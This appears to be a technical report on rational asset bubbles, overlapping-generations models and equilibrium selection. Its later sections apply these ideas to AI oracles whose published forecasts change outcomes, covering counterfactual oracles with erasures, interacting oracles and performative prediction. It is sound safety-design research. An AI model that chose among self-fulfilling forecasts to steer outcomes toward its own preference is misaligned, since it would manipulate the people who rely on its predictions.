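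The difference in price between a freehold and an otherwise identical leasehold is the present value of owning the property after the lease ends. If buyers' discount rate exceeds rent growth by two percentage points a year, rents due after 700 years account for less than a millionth of a home's value. Without a bubble, a freehold and a 700-year leasehold should therefore sell for practically the same price.

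A rational bubble would break this equality. In the last year of a lease, nobody would pay more than a year's use of the home is worth, because there is nothing left to resell. Buyers in the year before know this, so they would not pay extra either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year back to the present. Only the freehold, which has no last year, can contain a bubble. If bubbles made up a fifth of freehold prices, leaseholds of the same quality would sell for a fifth less.

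Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel compared sales of similar properties and found no such difference, even in periods when many people thought there was a housing bubble. In related work, they found that homes with about 100 years left on the lease sold for at least 10% less than comparable freeholds, so buyers did take the length of leases into account.

This result largely avoids Hamilton and Whiteman's objection, because a new railway line, lower interest rates or an unfounded rumor about future rents would affect both kinds of ownership almost equally, whether or not the economist knew about it. The remaining risk is that an unmeasured difference between the properties or contracts, such as ground rent, happens to cancel out a bubble.

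The comparison excludes bubbles that depend on an unlimited future, the kind that McCallum's criterion and the transversality condition are meant to remove. It does not show that the homes were worth their price, because both prices would be too high by the same amount if buyers overestimated rents for the next 20 years or hoped to resell soon to someone more optimistic. The result also does not extend directly to shares or money, because there is no 700-year version of either to compare them with.

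### How far a verdict reaches

Tests can rule out particular kinds of bubble more convincingly than they can show that one exists. Gürkaynak concludes that the best tests can show that data are inconsistent with a bubble, but none can show that a bubble is the only plausible explanation. The leasehold comparison provides the clearest support for McCallum's hypothesis, though only for one type of asset in two countries. For shares, the hypothesis has survived mainly because its defenders can always propose a richer model of fundamentals, which is much weaker support.

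A finding of no bubble also applies only to the dates in the sample. In Evans's example, a bubble that has just collapsed to 0.5 takes about 14 years to double at a growth rate of 5%. If the fundamental price is 100, no test could detect the bubble during those years, but it could grow quickly later.

Tests for explosive growth also cannot detect belief-driven solutions that stay bounded. In the coin-toss solution of y(t) = 2 E[y(t+1)], any deviation halves each period on average. Diba and Grossman's tests would classify this solution as stationary, and the procedure of Phillips and colleagues would normally detect no explosive growth, although every movement in y comes from the coin. An economist can look for such sunspots by estimating a complete model, as Lubik and Schorfheide did, but unobserved fundamentals are then a problem again.

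## Weighing what exclusion can cost

Tests for bubbles can help show whether markets follow the fundamental solution, but not whether people benefit when markets follow it. In some economies, everyone would be better off with a bubble. The simplest example is money, because a banknote pays its owner nothing and so has a fundamental value of zero. People accept it only because they expect others to accept it later.

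### Two values for the same money

In a simple example economy, each person lives for two periods and receives 3 units of food when young and 1 when old. Food spoils, and all generations are the same size. Lifetime utility is the sum of the natural logarithms of consumption in the two periods. Young people would like to lend some of their food and get it back later, but the old will not live to repay them and the next generation is not yet born. If money is worthless, everyone consumes 3 units when young and 1 when old, for a utility of 1.10.

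Now suppose the old own a fixed stock of money. Each young person buys some of it for 1 unit of food, expecting the next generation to do the same. Everyone then consumes 2 units in each period, for a utility of 1.39. This gives each person the same utility as consuming 15% more in both periods of the economy without money. The first old generation also gains, because each member consumes 2 units instead of 1.

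Let m be the value of the money stock per young person, in units of food, and m' its value one period later. A young person gives up m and receives m' when old, so each unit saved returns m'/m. People save until a further unit would cost them as much utility now as it brings later:

1/(3 − m) = (m'/m) / (1 + m').

This simplifies to

m' = m / (3 − 2m),

which has steady states at m = 0 and m = 1. Money can also start at any value in between, and then it gradually becomes worthless:

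| Period | Value of money | Lifetime utility of people born in that period |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1.30 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 1.10 |

Values above 1 are impossible. If money started at 1.1, it would have to be worth 5.5 two periods later, but the young have only 3 units to spend.

A rule that values money at its fundamentals selects the steady state m = 0, while a root count supports the other steady state, m = 1. The value of money is a jump variable, and the root at each steady state is the slope of the equation for m'. The slope is 3 at m = 1, so only one solution stays close to it, and 1/3 at m = 0, so infinitely many paths lead there.

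The rules give different results because the first compares the price of money with its payouts, while the second covers only solutions near a steady state that the economist has already chosen, as with the liquidity trap. Banning explosive paths does not resolve the disagreement, because every path in the table is bounded. A transversality condition does not resolve it either, because nobody in this economy plans more than two periods ahead.

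Learning favors the solution in which money has value. If people expect money to be worth 0.1 next period, the young will pay 0.25 for it now. If people then expect 0.25, the young will pay 0.5, and after that 0.75. Beliefs approach 1 from any positive starting point, so m = 1 is E-stable and m = 0 is not.

### Saving when returns are below growth

This economy is a version of Paul Samuelson's 1958 model. *Bubble Economics* (Hirano and Toda, 2023) solves the model for any pair of incomes. When people care equally about both periods, money can have value only if they receive more when young than when old. If they received 1 unit when young and 3 when old, nobody would want to save, so money would have to be worthless.

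The general condition compares the interest rate without a bubble to the economy's growth rate. A person with 3 units of food now and 1 later would give up a little now even if only a third of it came back, an interest rate of −67%. The example economy does not grow, so its growth rate of zero is higher than the interest rate.

In 1985, Jean Tirole extended the argument to economies with capital. Suppose the population grows by 2% a period and capital earns 1%. A young person who invests 1 unit receives 1.01 when old. If every young person gave 1 unit to the old instead, each would later receive 1.02, because the next generation is 2% larger. The economy has accumulated too much capital, and everyone could gain by investing less. A bubble can reduce this overinvestment by drawing savings away from capital until the return on capital rises to the growth rate.

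Tirole claimed that the solution with a lasting bubble is Pareto efficient (nobody could gain without someone else losing) but gave no formal proof. Bosi, Le Van and Pham (2025), in *To Bubble or Not to Bubble*, proved this for an economy with constant incomes and no capital. When such an economy has many solutions, a higher initial asset price gives every generation a higher utility. Only the solution with the highest price is efficient, so most of the solutions with bubbles are inefficient too. For example, the path that starts at 0.9 in the table contains a bubble, but everyone would be better off if money kept a value of 1.

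### Crowding out, crowding in and collapse

Pham and Toda (2025), in *Comment on 'Asset Bubbles and Overlapping Generations'*, show that in Tirole's model a higher initial asset price leads to less capital and lower wages in every later period. Having less capital helps if the economy had too much. It would do harm if capital earned more than the growth rate, but then a bubble could not last in that model because it would outgrow the economy.

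Models of harmful bubbles therefore add other features, such as limits on borrowing or benefits of investment that investors do not receive. In *Credit, Land Speculation, and Long-Run Economic Growth* (2024), entrepreneurs buy land instead of investing in productive capital, but higher land prices give them more collateral to borrow against, which raises investment. The paper derives conditions under which land speculation reduces investment more than the extra collateral raises it, and argues that this is normally the case, so the speculation slows growth.

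*Credit Expansion, Land Speculation, and Low-Interest-Rate Policy* (2025) finds that easier credit for real estate reduces long-run productivity and growth, while easier credit for capital investment increases them. People who own land when the policy changes gain from the unexpected rise in land prices, even if later generations lose.

A speculative asset can also increase investment. Suppose someone has 100 to invest. Their only project this year returns 2%, but next year they will have one that returns 20%. If they can buy an asset that returns 5% in the meantime, they will have 105 for the good project instead of 102. *Recurrent Stochastic Fluctuations with Financial Speculation* (2024) studies an economy in which people alternate between good and poor projects like these. If the asset's dividends are small enough, introducing it raises capital, output, consumption and wages.

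Gains and losses can also fall on different people. *Housing Bubbles with Phase Transitions* (2023) cites a model by Graczyk and Phan with no rental market, in which a housing bubble prices poor households out of buying a home.

A collapse hurts whoever holds the asset at the time. If money in the two-period economy unexpectedly became worthless, people who had given up 1 unit for it would consume 2 units and then 1. Their utility would be 0.69, below the 1.10 they would have had without money.

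People can still benefit from money that might collapse if they know the risk. If money has a 10% chance of becoming worthless each period, young people will hold 0.89 units of it, and their expected utility will be 1.32. The generation that suffers the collapse will have a utility of only 0.74. Nobody in this economy has to buy money, so offering it cannot reduce anyone's expected utility below 1.10. People lack this protection if a bubble changes wages or housing prices, because these changes also affect those who never buy the asset.

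### Economies with no bubble-free solution

So far, there has always been a bubble-free solution to fall back on. Hirano and Toda (2023), in *Bubble Necessity Theorem*, prove that some economies have none. Their condition is

R < G_d < G,

where each letter stands for a growth factor, so that 1.02 means growth of 2%. G is the long-run growth of the economy, G_d is that of the asset's payouts, and R is the interest factor that would prevail if people did not trade the asset. The main version of the theorem also assumes that the growth of young people's incomes, the ratio of old people's incomes to theirs, and people's willingness to postpone consumption all settle down in the long run.

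The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose there is no bubble. The asset's price then equals the present value of its payouts and grows at the same rate as they do.
2. The economy grows faster, so the asset becomes negligible relative to incomes, and people end up consuming almost exactly what they receive.
3. The interest factor therefore approaches R, which is below the growth factor of the payouts.
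4. At that interest rate, the present value of the payouts is infinite, which is impossible because the young have only finite incomes to spend.

In the two-period economy, R is 1/3 and G is 1. Suppose money now pays 0.05 units of food next period, with the payout halving each period after that. G_d is then 1/2, so the theorem applies. The payouts add up to 0.1, but in the only solution the price starts at about 1.02 and settles toward 1. If the price started at 0.9, it would have to fall to 0.70, 0.41 and 0.18, and would be negative by period 8.

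Bosi and colleagues classify all the solutions for economies with constant incomes. Their results give the following verdicts for this one:

| Payout in period t | Solutions | Is the bubble-free solution efficient? |
|---|---|---|
| None | One without a bubble and infinitely many with one | No |
| 0.1 × (1/4)^t | One without a bubble and infinitely many with one | No |
| 0.1 × (1/2)^t | One, with a bubble | There is none |
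| 0.1 | One, without a bubble | Yes |

In the third row, a rule that accepts only fundamental solutions leaves the economist with no solution at all.

Economists dispute how many actual economies resemble that row. Manuel Santos and Michael Woodford concluded in 1997 that bubbles are possible only under relatively fragile conditions. McCallum argued in 1987 that productive land prevents the excess of capital that makes bubbles useful. If land prices grow with the economy at 2% a year and rent adds 3%, land returns 5%. Other assets must match that return, so the interest rate is above the growth rate.

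Hirano and Toda (2025), in *Land and Infinite Debt Rollover*, accept this conclusion whenever rents remain a significant share of output, and prove that every solution is then efficient and free of bubbles. But McCallum assumed that the economy settles into a steady state, and rents can grow more slowly than output. In an example from Hirano and Toda's earlier paper, one sector uses only labor and the other uses labor and land in equal measure. If productivity grows by 2% a period in the first sector and 1% in the second, wages and land prices rise by 2% while rents hardly grow, so the price of land must contain a bubble.

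The theorem also needs stronger assumptions when there is capital. Pham and Toda found a counterexample to an early version stated by Tirole. In it, the economy starts with so little capital that buying the asset uses up savings needed for investment. Wages and capital then shrink toward zero, the interest rate rises without limit, and the asset's price equals its fundamental value throughout. Pham and Toda restore Tirole's result for economies that start with enough capital and small enough payouts.

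The conditions are also hard to check because they depend on the infinite future and on an interest rate that nobody observes. Suppose payouts fall relative to incomes as 1/t in one economy and as 1/t² in another. The long-run growth factors are the same in both, but Bosi and colleagues show that, if interest rates without the asset are low enough, the first economy has no bubble and the second must have one. No finite set of data can show which pattern payouts will follow forever.

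Hirano and Toda looked for signs of such a bubble in Iowa farmland, where annual rent fell from 7.5% of the price in 1994 to 2.3% in 2025. A lower discount rate could also explain this fall, so they compared districts. Suppose land costs 25 times its annual rent in one district and 33 times in another. Lowering the discount rate by one percentage point might raise these ratios to 33 and 50, which widens the proportional gap between them. A bubble worth 20 times the rent in both districts would raise them to 45 and 53, which narrows that gap.

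Iowa's land prices did converge, and Hirano and Toda estimate that a bubble made up half of the average price in 2025. The estimate assumes that differences in fundamentals between districts were stable and that the bubble was equally large relative to rent everywhere. The comparison of freeholds and leaseholds found no bubble in British or Singaporean housing. However, Hirano and Toda report Domeij and Ellingsen's objection that laws helping leaseholders acquire the freehold may have left the British comparison with little power to detect a bubble. The objection does not apply to Singapore.

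### Policies that select the efficient solution

If a bubble makes everyone better off, a government may want to make it last. One method is to add a small payout to money, as José Scheinkman did in a 1978 model. In the two-period economy, a payout that halves each period is enough to exclude worthless money and all the declining paths, but one that shrinks to a quarter each period is not. In other models, solutions that cycle or fluctuate at random may remain.

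Dognini (2026), in *Selection of Efficient Monetary Equilibria Through Aggregate Real Savings-Based Taylor Rule*, proposes using interest rates instead. In his model, young people save by buying government bonds, and the government repays old bonds by selling new ones. He argues that an inflation target alone would generally lead to an inefficient solution, however strongly the central bank responds to inflation.

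Suppose each young person in the two-period economy faces government debt worth 2 units of food at last period's prices. With an inflation target of 100% a period, or about 2.3% a year over 30 years, prices double and the debt is worth 1, its efficient value. At 300%, or about 4.7% a year, it is worth only 0.5. Savings then fall to 0.25, 0.1 and eventually almost nothing, although inflation stays on target forever. A target of 150% would leave no solution, because the declining path would eventually require a negative nominal interest rate, which the model excludes.

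Dognini's rule replaces the inflation target with a ceiling and adds a floor for savings as a share of young people's income. The central bank raises its interest rate if inflation goes above the ceiling or savings fall below the floor. With a floor of 20%, or 0.6 units, every declining path eventually violates the rule, and only the efficient solution remains. The ceiling doesn't need to be exact, since inflation can be below it.

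The rule identifies the efficient solution more convincingly than it explains how people would reach it. Dognini counts a solution as stable if it gives the central bank no reason to change its announced interest rates, but does not model how the economy reaches one. He also proves that any fixed path of nominal rates is compatible with every possible path of real savings. If people respond to a higher nominal rate by expecting correspondingly higher inflation, the real return stays the same and so do their savings. The result also requires an economy in which people save little only when returns are low relative to growth.

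### Efficiency as a separate question

The last two rows of the payout table show that a bubble may make little difference to people's welfare. If the asset pays 0.1 units forever, its price is about 1.04, which equals the present value of its payouts. If the payouts halve each period, its price settles near 1 and is almost entirely a bubble. In both cases people consume about 2 units in each period of life, and both solutions are efficient. A fundamentals-only rule excludes the second solution but not the first.

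Bosi and colleagues also construct an economy in which a bubble lasts but the outcome is still inefficient. Incomes roughly double each period and the bubble remains worth about a sixth of young people's income, but a further transfer between generations could make everyone better off.

A fundamentals-only rule therefore doesn't rank outcomes by welfare. It tests whether payouts account for a price, not whether the outcome is efficient, meaning that no other allocation would help someone without harming anyone else. An economist who applies the rule has to compare the welfare of the outcomes separately, and so would the designer of a predictor that could prefer the better of two self-fulfilling forecasts.

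If the fundamental solution is worse, a government can sometimes improve it by changing the fundamentals. In the two-period economy, it could take 1 unit from each young person and give it to the old as a pension. Everyone would then have 2 units in each period and no reason to save. Money would be worthless, but utility would still be 1.39. The pension still requires trust, because each generation pays in only if it expects the next to do the same or if the government can compel it.

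## Defining fundamentals when the forecast changes the outcome

To restrict a predictor to fundamentals, a designer needs to know what they are. In the asset model, the fundamentals are the payout and the required return. McCallum calls a variable extraneous if it appears in none of the model's equations and affects the outcome only because people "(arbitrarily)" expect it to.

A published forecast is neither a fundamental nor a sunspot. Suppose an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, tells investors that a company has a 90% chance of success. The forecast works through their expectations, as a sunspot does. But investors read it and send the company money, so an accurate model of the company has to include the forecast, just as it would include a bank loan.

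There are at least three ways to redraw the line. The designer could use the forecast that would be correct if nobody read it, list the variables that would matter if nobody published forecasts, or count beliefs themselves as fundamentals. The company founder's case is a useful test for all three. Heitzig gives its reaction function as

g(p) = p + (p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(−25p/12 − 25/36).

The product is zero when p is 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, so these are the self-consistent forecasts. If the oracle gives no answer, the company's chance of success is 0.4.

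### The forecast that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed a counterfactual oracle that reports this last number. It works in three steps:

1. The oracle records its answer before anyone sees it.
2. In a small, random share of cases, called erasures, the system hides the answer permanently. An automated judge waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
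3. In all other cases, the oracle gets no reward and the system switches it off. Only then do people read the answer.

The reward follows a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest average reward for reporting the true expected value. Since the oracle is rewarded only when its answer is erased, its best answer is the expected outcome when that happens. The answer cannot affect that outcome, so there is no loop and only one correct forecast, 0.4 for the founder. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as two parallel worlds. The oracle's reward depends only on the world in which nobody reads the answer, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the world in which someone does.

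Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people could read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. For a company that would have earned 6, the network learned to predict 6, but publishing that number raised the profit to 7.8. The self-consistent forecast would have been 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on erased predictions but not on published ones.

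Heitzig objects that someone who reads the answer is no longer in the situation it describes. If the oracle tells the founder's investors 0.4, her chance of success falls to 0.31. The forecast is still true as a conditional statement, because her chance would have been 0.4 if nobody had read it. But investors who want to know her current chance need a different number.

For other questions, people need the conditional statement. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, a 2021 paper that places the erasures only in the oracle's internal model of the world, points out that people who ask about future risks want forecasts that prevent themselves from coming true. In the earlier flood example, every published forecast is wrong, but the unread forecast is that a flood is certain, which gives the town a reason to build defences.

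The design also needs outcomes that a judge can observe after an erasure. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, operators ask whether a medical treatment will work, and the answer is informative only if doctors would still test the treatment after an erasure. The operators also must not put the same question to a second oracle, because the first would then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

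In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes show that this last problem can bring back the self-fulfilling forecasts. Suppose two companies each have a counterfactual oracle, and each oracle assumes that people will read the other's answer but not its own. In the earlier election, where the unread forecast was 52%, both oracles would have to predict 52.5%, the self-fulfilling answer. In the founder's case, they could agree on 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9.

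### Variables that would matter without published forecasts

Hiding the oracle's answer does not remove other people's beliefs. If the asset with a fundamental price of 100 sells for 110 because of a bubble, the unread forecast for next year is 110.50. The oracle did not cause the bubble, but its forecast still includes it. To exclude the bubble, a designer has to restrict which variables the forecast can depend on, as McCallum's criterion does.

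Woodford (1994), in *Nonstandard Indicators for Monetary Policy*, distinguishes two kinds of inflation indicators. Some predict inflation because they measure its underlying causes, whether or not market participants understand those causes. Others, including many market prices, respond to the causes only if participants notice them and expect inflation to follow. Woodford argues that a central bank should prefer the first kind. For the founder, customer orders would be an indicator of the first kind, while a share price would partly reflect investors' hopes.

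The designer cannot find these variables just by checking which ones predict the outcome. In Woodford's simplest model, inflation is the sum of an indicator, the effect of policy and unpredictable noise. If the central bank always offsets the indicator exactly, only the noise remains, so the indicator has no predictive power in a regression. But if the bank stopped watching the indicator, changes in it would affect inflation. Similarly, if a town always builds defences when a forecaster reports high water, the river level may no longer predict floods. To work out what would happen without the forecasts, the designer needs a causal model of how people respond to them.

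A world without forecasts is also hard to specify. Rubi and Johannes note that if the oracle did not exist, people would have a reason to build one. A world in which nobody could build one might be too different from ours to be informative. They suggest imagining that a simple predictor with fixed answers replaces the oracle. This gives a single answer, but it depends on what the replacement forecasts. The founder's chance of success is 0.42 if investors read a fixed forecast of 0.5, and about 0.855 if they read 0.85.

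Even a correct list of variables may leave more than one possible forecast. It would prevent an oracle from choosing between 0.1 and 0.9 by coin toss, because the coin is not on the list. But all three self-consistent forecasts are compatible with the same product, costs and customers, so choosing among them requires a further rule, as in McCallum's money-demand model.

### Beliefs as a fundamental

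Roger Farmer accepts that beliefs help to determine the outcome and adds them to the model. In the economy that Farmer (2010), in *Animal Spirits, Persistent Unemployment and the Belief Function*, describes, firms spend resources on recruiting, and both firms and workers take wages as given. The model then has fewer equations than unknowns, so any unemployment rate can persist. Standard models of this kind add an equation for how workers and firms bargain over wages. Farmer instead adds a belief function,

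E[Δx(t+1)] = Δx(t) + b(t),

where x is the logarithm of total spending in the economy (nominal GDP) and b is a shock to beliefs. If spending grew by 5% and b is −2 percentage points, people expect growth of 3%. Combined with the equations for spending decisions and interest rates, this determines output and inflation. People's expectations are still rational, because their forecast errors average zero.

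Farmer gives the belief function the same status as preferences and technology. He estimated his model and a New Keynesian one on US data from 1952 to 2007 and found odds of about 170 to 1 in favor of his. He cautions against reading too much into a single data set. He and Andreas Beyer had also shown that some models driven by self-fulfilling beliefs are equivalent to New Keynesian models with a unique solution, so data from a period with one policy rule may not distinguish them.

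A belief function can explain why one solution occurs, but it no longer excludes bubbles. If buyers believe in the asset's bubble, that belief becomes a fundamental and 110 becomes the fundamental price.

Farmer's approach has a further weakness when the forecaster is influential. In his economy, the public's beliefs come from outside the model and supply the missing equation. But if investors believe whatever the oracle announces, their belief function is "expected chance of success = p". That does not supply the missing equation, because p is the number the oracle has to choose, and all three answers remain possible. Beliefs measured before the oracle speaks would avoid this circularity, but they already affect the unread forecast, because investors act on them even when they do not see the oracle's answer.

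### Following the answer as the forecast gains influence

A designer can adapt McCallum's continuity test to combine the unread forecast with the self-consistent forecasts. The version for public forecasts is this report's own, not McCallum's or Heitzig's.

Let s measure how much influence the forecast has, from 0 for none to 1 for its full effect. In the founder's case, a forecast is self-consistent at influence s if

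p = 0.4(1 − s) + s g(p).

At s = 0, the only solution is the unread forecast, 0.4. At s = 1, the solutions are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. The rule is to start at 0.4 and follow the solution as s rises. It falls to 0.30 at s = 0.56, 0.20 at s = 0.81 and 0.1 at s = 1. The table also shows the results for unread forecasts of 0.79 and 0.85.

| Influence s | Unread forecast 0.40 | Unread forecast 0.79 | Unread forecast 0.85 |
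|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The rule gives a self-consistent answer without using anyone's preferences about the outcome. A forecaster reaches the same answer by repeatedly publishing a number and replacing it with the result. Starting from 0.4, the forecasts fall to 0.31, 0.23, 0.17 and eventually 0.1. Heitzig uses this sequence to construct a range of values for the oracle to report, instead of a single forecast.

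The number s can also be the probability that people see the forecast, with the system erasing a fraction 1 − s of its answers. The equation stays the same if a forecast counts as correct when it matches the average result over all cases. With an unread forecast of 0.4, the two optimistic solutions exist only when s is above about 0.99, so if the system erased 2% of the answers, the only correct forecast would be about 0.11.

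The published answer depends heavily on the unread forecast, which is the starting value. Any starting value between 0.1 and 0.8 leads to 0.1, and any between 0.8 and 0.9 leads to 0.9. An error of 0.02 in estimating an unread forecast near 0.8 could therefore change the published answer from 0.1 to 0.9. The choice of definition can change it too, since a fixed replacement forecast of 0.5 gives a starting value of 0.42 and leads to 0.1, while a replacement of 0.85 leads to 0.9.

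The path may also fold back. When the unread forecast is 0.79, the solution falls slowly to about 0.74 as s approaches 0.784. The curve then continues only if s decreases to 0.765 before rising again. A forecaster who only increased s would see the answer jump from 0.74 to about 0.47. The curve still connects 0.79 to 0.1, but the argument from continuity is weaker because a tiny increase in influence causes a large change in the answer.

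If the reaction function has a jump, the path can end. In the flood example, the unread forecast is 1. As s rises, the self-consistent forecast falls to 0.5, the lowest forecast at which the town will build defences. When s exceeds 0.5, no self-consistent forecast exists.

The rule limits the oracle's discretion, because once the designer has fixed the unread forecast and the way influence grows, the oracle cannot choose the answer it prefers. However, the forecast the rule selects is not necessarily better for anyone. It gives the founder a 10% chance of success, although a forecast of 90% would have been equally correct.

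### Past forecasts that become fundamentals

An oracle usually publishes more than one forecast, and earlier ones change the situation it has to predict. Suppose it arbitrarily announced 0.9 last year, and in response investors sent money and the founder hired engineers. Her company would now have a good chance of success even if the oracle published nothing more.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose this year's unread forecast is 0.4 plus a fraction k = 0.9 of the difference between last year's forecast and 0.4. Last year's forecast of 0.9 raises the unread forecast to 0.85, and the path leads to 0.9 again. If the oracle had announced 0.1 last year instead, the unread forecast would be 0.13 and the path would lead to 0.1. Either forecast therefore repeats every year, and each year's answer correctly follows from that year's fundamentals.

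With k = 0.6, less of the effect lasts, so last year's 0.9 raises the unread forecast only to 0.7, and the path returns to 0.1. An arbitrary forecast can therefore become permanent only if its effects last long enough, which here means k must be above 0.8.

McCallum's criterion doesn't remove this influence, because last year's investment paid for equipment that still exists. An erasure doesn't remove it either, because it hides only today's answer. A designer could ask what would happen if the oracle had never published anything, but the answer would describe a company without its current staff and equipment. The longer the oracle has been publishing, the less the founder would learn from that answer about the company she runs.

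Past forecasts can also affect new ones through the oracle's training data. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose to label most text as a record that someone made a claim, with its source and date, and not as a fact. An old forecast of 0.9 would then be evidence that the oracle made that forecast, which the predictor would not have to treat as true. Their training also never rewards the predictor for the effects of its published answers. These measures keep the predictor from treating its earlier forecasts as independent evidence, but an accurate predictor still has to account for the engineers the founder hired.

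### Central banks that react to private forecasts

Economists have studied a similar loop in monetary policy. Some proposed that central banks adjust interest rates in response to private inflation forecasts. Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, found that there is typically no rational expectations solution if the bank tries to keep forecasts exactly on target. Less strict rules that react to forecasts are particularly likely to allow many solutions. They concluded that private forecasts may contain useful information, but that the bank ultimately has to rely on its own structural model of the economy.

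A simplified example, not from their paper, shows how a solution can fail to exist. Suppose forecasters notice a disturbance that would raise inflation one point above target, but the bank can see only their forecasts. The bank reduces inflation by k points for each point by which the forecast exceeds the target. If the correct forecast is f points above target, then f = 1 − kf, so f = 1/(1 + k). If k is 9, the forecast is 0.1 points above target. A larger k brings the forecast closer to target, which leaves the bank less of a signal to react to. A correct forecast cannot be exactly on target, because the bank would then not act and inflation would rise by a point.

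McCallum replied to the warning about many solutions with a model in which the bank sets its interest rate based on expected inflation. In the MSV solution, output and inflation depend only on the current disturbance, which lasts one period. Expected inflation is therefore always on target, and the strength of the bank's reaction makes no difference. With parameter values from Clarida, Gali and Gertler, other solutions appear once the bank raises its rate by more than about 14.2 points for each point of expected inflation. In these solutions, past inflation affects current inflation even though it appears in none of the model's equations. McCallum argued that if the MSV solution is the one that occurs in practice, a strong reaction to forecasts is harmless.

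That reply depends on a hypothesis about what people in markets will expect. Cochrane objected that the MSV criterion seems philosophical rather than economic, since it gives people no reason to expect the solution it selects. The objection is weaker for an influential oracle, because its designer can decide which self-consistent forecast it publishes, and readers who believe the forecast will make it come true. The designer still needs a correct model of how readers react. A selection rule also cannot help when no self-consistent forecast exists, which was Bernanke and Woodford's other warning.

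## Limiting influence so that one self-consistent forecast exists

When several forecasts are self-consistent, the designer needs a rule for choosing among them. If readers react weakly enough to what the predictor publishes, only one self-consistent forecast exists, so the designer doesn't need such a rule.

The main result of this kind comes from machine learning. When data change, developers often retrain a deployed model on new data. If people act on the model's predictions, the new data partly reflect the old model. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt call a model performatively stable if it is optimal for the data its deployment produces, so that retraining it on those data returns the same model.

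### Retraining as a contraction

Let θ be the model, here a single number, and let the loss measure how badly θ fits a data point. The theorem uses three quantities:

- The sensitivity e is the most by which the data distribution can shift when θ changes by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues measure the shift by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance over which probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.
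- The loss is γ-strongly convex if its slope rises by at least γ for each unit increase in θ.
- The loss is β-smooth if its slope changes by at most β for each unit change in θ or in the data point.

If e is below γ/β, exactly one model is stable, and repeated retraining converges to it from any starting point. The proof starts with any two models, θ₁ and θ₂, and the models G(θ₁) and G(θ₂) that retraining produces from their data.

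1. G(θ₂) minimizes the average loss on the second model's data, so the slope of that loss is zero there.
2. The two data distributions are at most e|θ₁ − θ₂| apart. Switching to the first model's data therefore changes the slope at G(θ₂) by at most βe|θ₁ − θ₂|.
3. On the first model's data, the slope is zero at G(θ₁) and changes by at least γ per unit of distance from it. At G(θ₂) its size is therefore at least γ|G(θ₁) − G(θ₂)|.
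4. Steps 2 and 3 together give |G(θ₁) − G(θ₂)| ≤ (eβ/γ)|θ₁ − θ₂|.

Let ρ = eβ/γ. If ρ is below 1, retraining is a contraction, meaning it brings any two different models closer together. Two different stable models cannot exist, because retraining would leave both unchanged and the distance between them would not shrink. Repeated retraining from any starting model produces changes that are each at most ρ times the previous one, so the models settle at a stable limit. This last step is Banach's fixed-point theorem. With many parameters, the argument uses gradients instead of slopes.

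Unlike Brouwer's theorem, a contraction guarantees a unique answer and provides a way to find it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner add that the result doesn't require a model that can predict perfectly.

### Stronger influence does not always create several answers

With squared loss, β and γ are equal, so the bound on sensitivity is 1. The best forecast is the average outcome. Suppose θ is a published forecast of the change in a company's sales, and the average outcome is 0.1 + eθ. Retraining then replaces θ with that average.

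| Value of e | Self-consistent forecast | Successive forecasts, starting from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.10, 0.18, 0.24, and eventually 0.5 |
| 1 | None | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, and so on without limit |
| 1.2 | −0.5 | 0.10, 0.22, 0.36, and ever further away |
| −1.2 | 0.045 | 0.10, −0.02, 0.12, −0.05, in widening swings |

At e = 1.2 a single self-consistent forecast still exists, but retraining moves the forecast away from it. A straight line crosses the diagonal at most once, however steep it is, unless it coincides with the diagonal.

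Several self-consistent forecasts can exist only if the reaction function bends or meets a limit. A probability, for example, has to stay between 0 and 1. If the average outcome at forecast θ is −0.1 + 1.2θ within those limits, the forecasts 0, 0.5 and 1 are all self-consistent. If it is 0.1 + 1.2θ with the same limits, only 1 is. Both reaction functions have a sensitivity of 1.2, so once the sensitivity exceeds the bound, it does not by itself determine how many self-consistent forecasts exist.

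### The Taylor principle as a contraction

The condition for a single bounded inflation path has the same form. The derivation here comes from neither literature. In the two-equation model of monetary policy,

π(t) = E[π(t+1)] / φ,

where φ is the central bank's response to inflation. One more point of expected inflation raises current inflation by 1/φ points. A response above one is therefore a sensitivity below one.

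Suppose M is the largest gap between two bounded solutions at any date. The gap today is at most the expected gap tomorrow divided by φ, so it cannot exceed M/φ. This is true at every date, so M cannot exceed M/φ. If φ is above one, M must therefore be zero and the two paths are the same. A response φ below −1 would also work, because 1/φ is then below one in absolute value.

The proof works only if M is finite. The path 1, 1.5, 2.25, ... moves arbitrarily far from zero, so there is no largest gap and the proof doesn't exclude it. Uniqueness therefore holds only among bounded paths, and Cochrane's objection about explosive paths remains. A single published forecast doesn't have this problem because any two numbers are a finite distance apart.

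The two cases also differ when the condition fails. If φ is 0.5, zero is still the only constant inflation rate that solves the equation, but infinitely many bounded inflation paths also solve it because expectations can change from one period to the next. The sales forecast with e = 1.2 still has only one self-consistent value, since a single forecast has no later periods in which to change.

### How conservative the bound is

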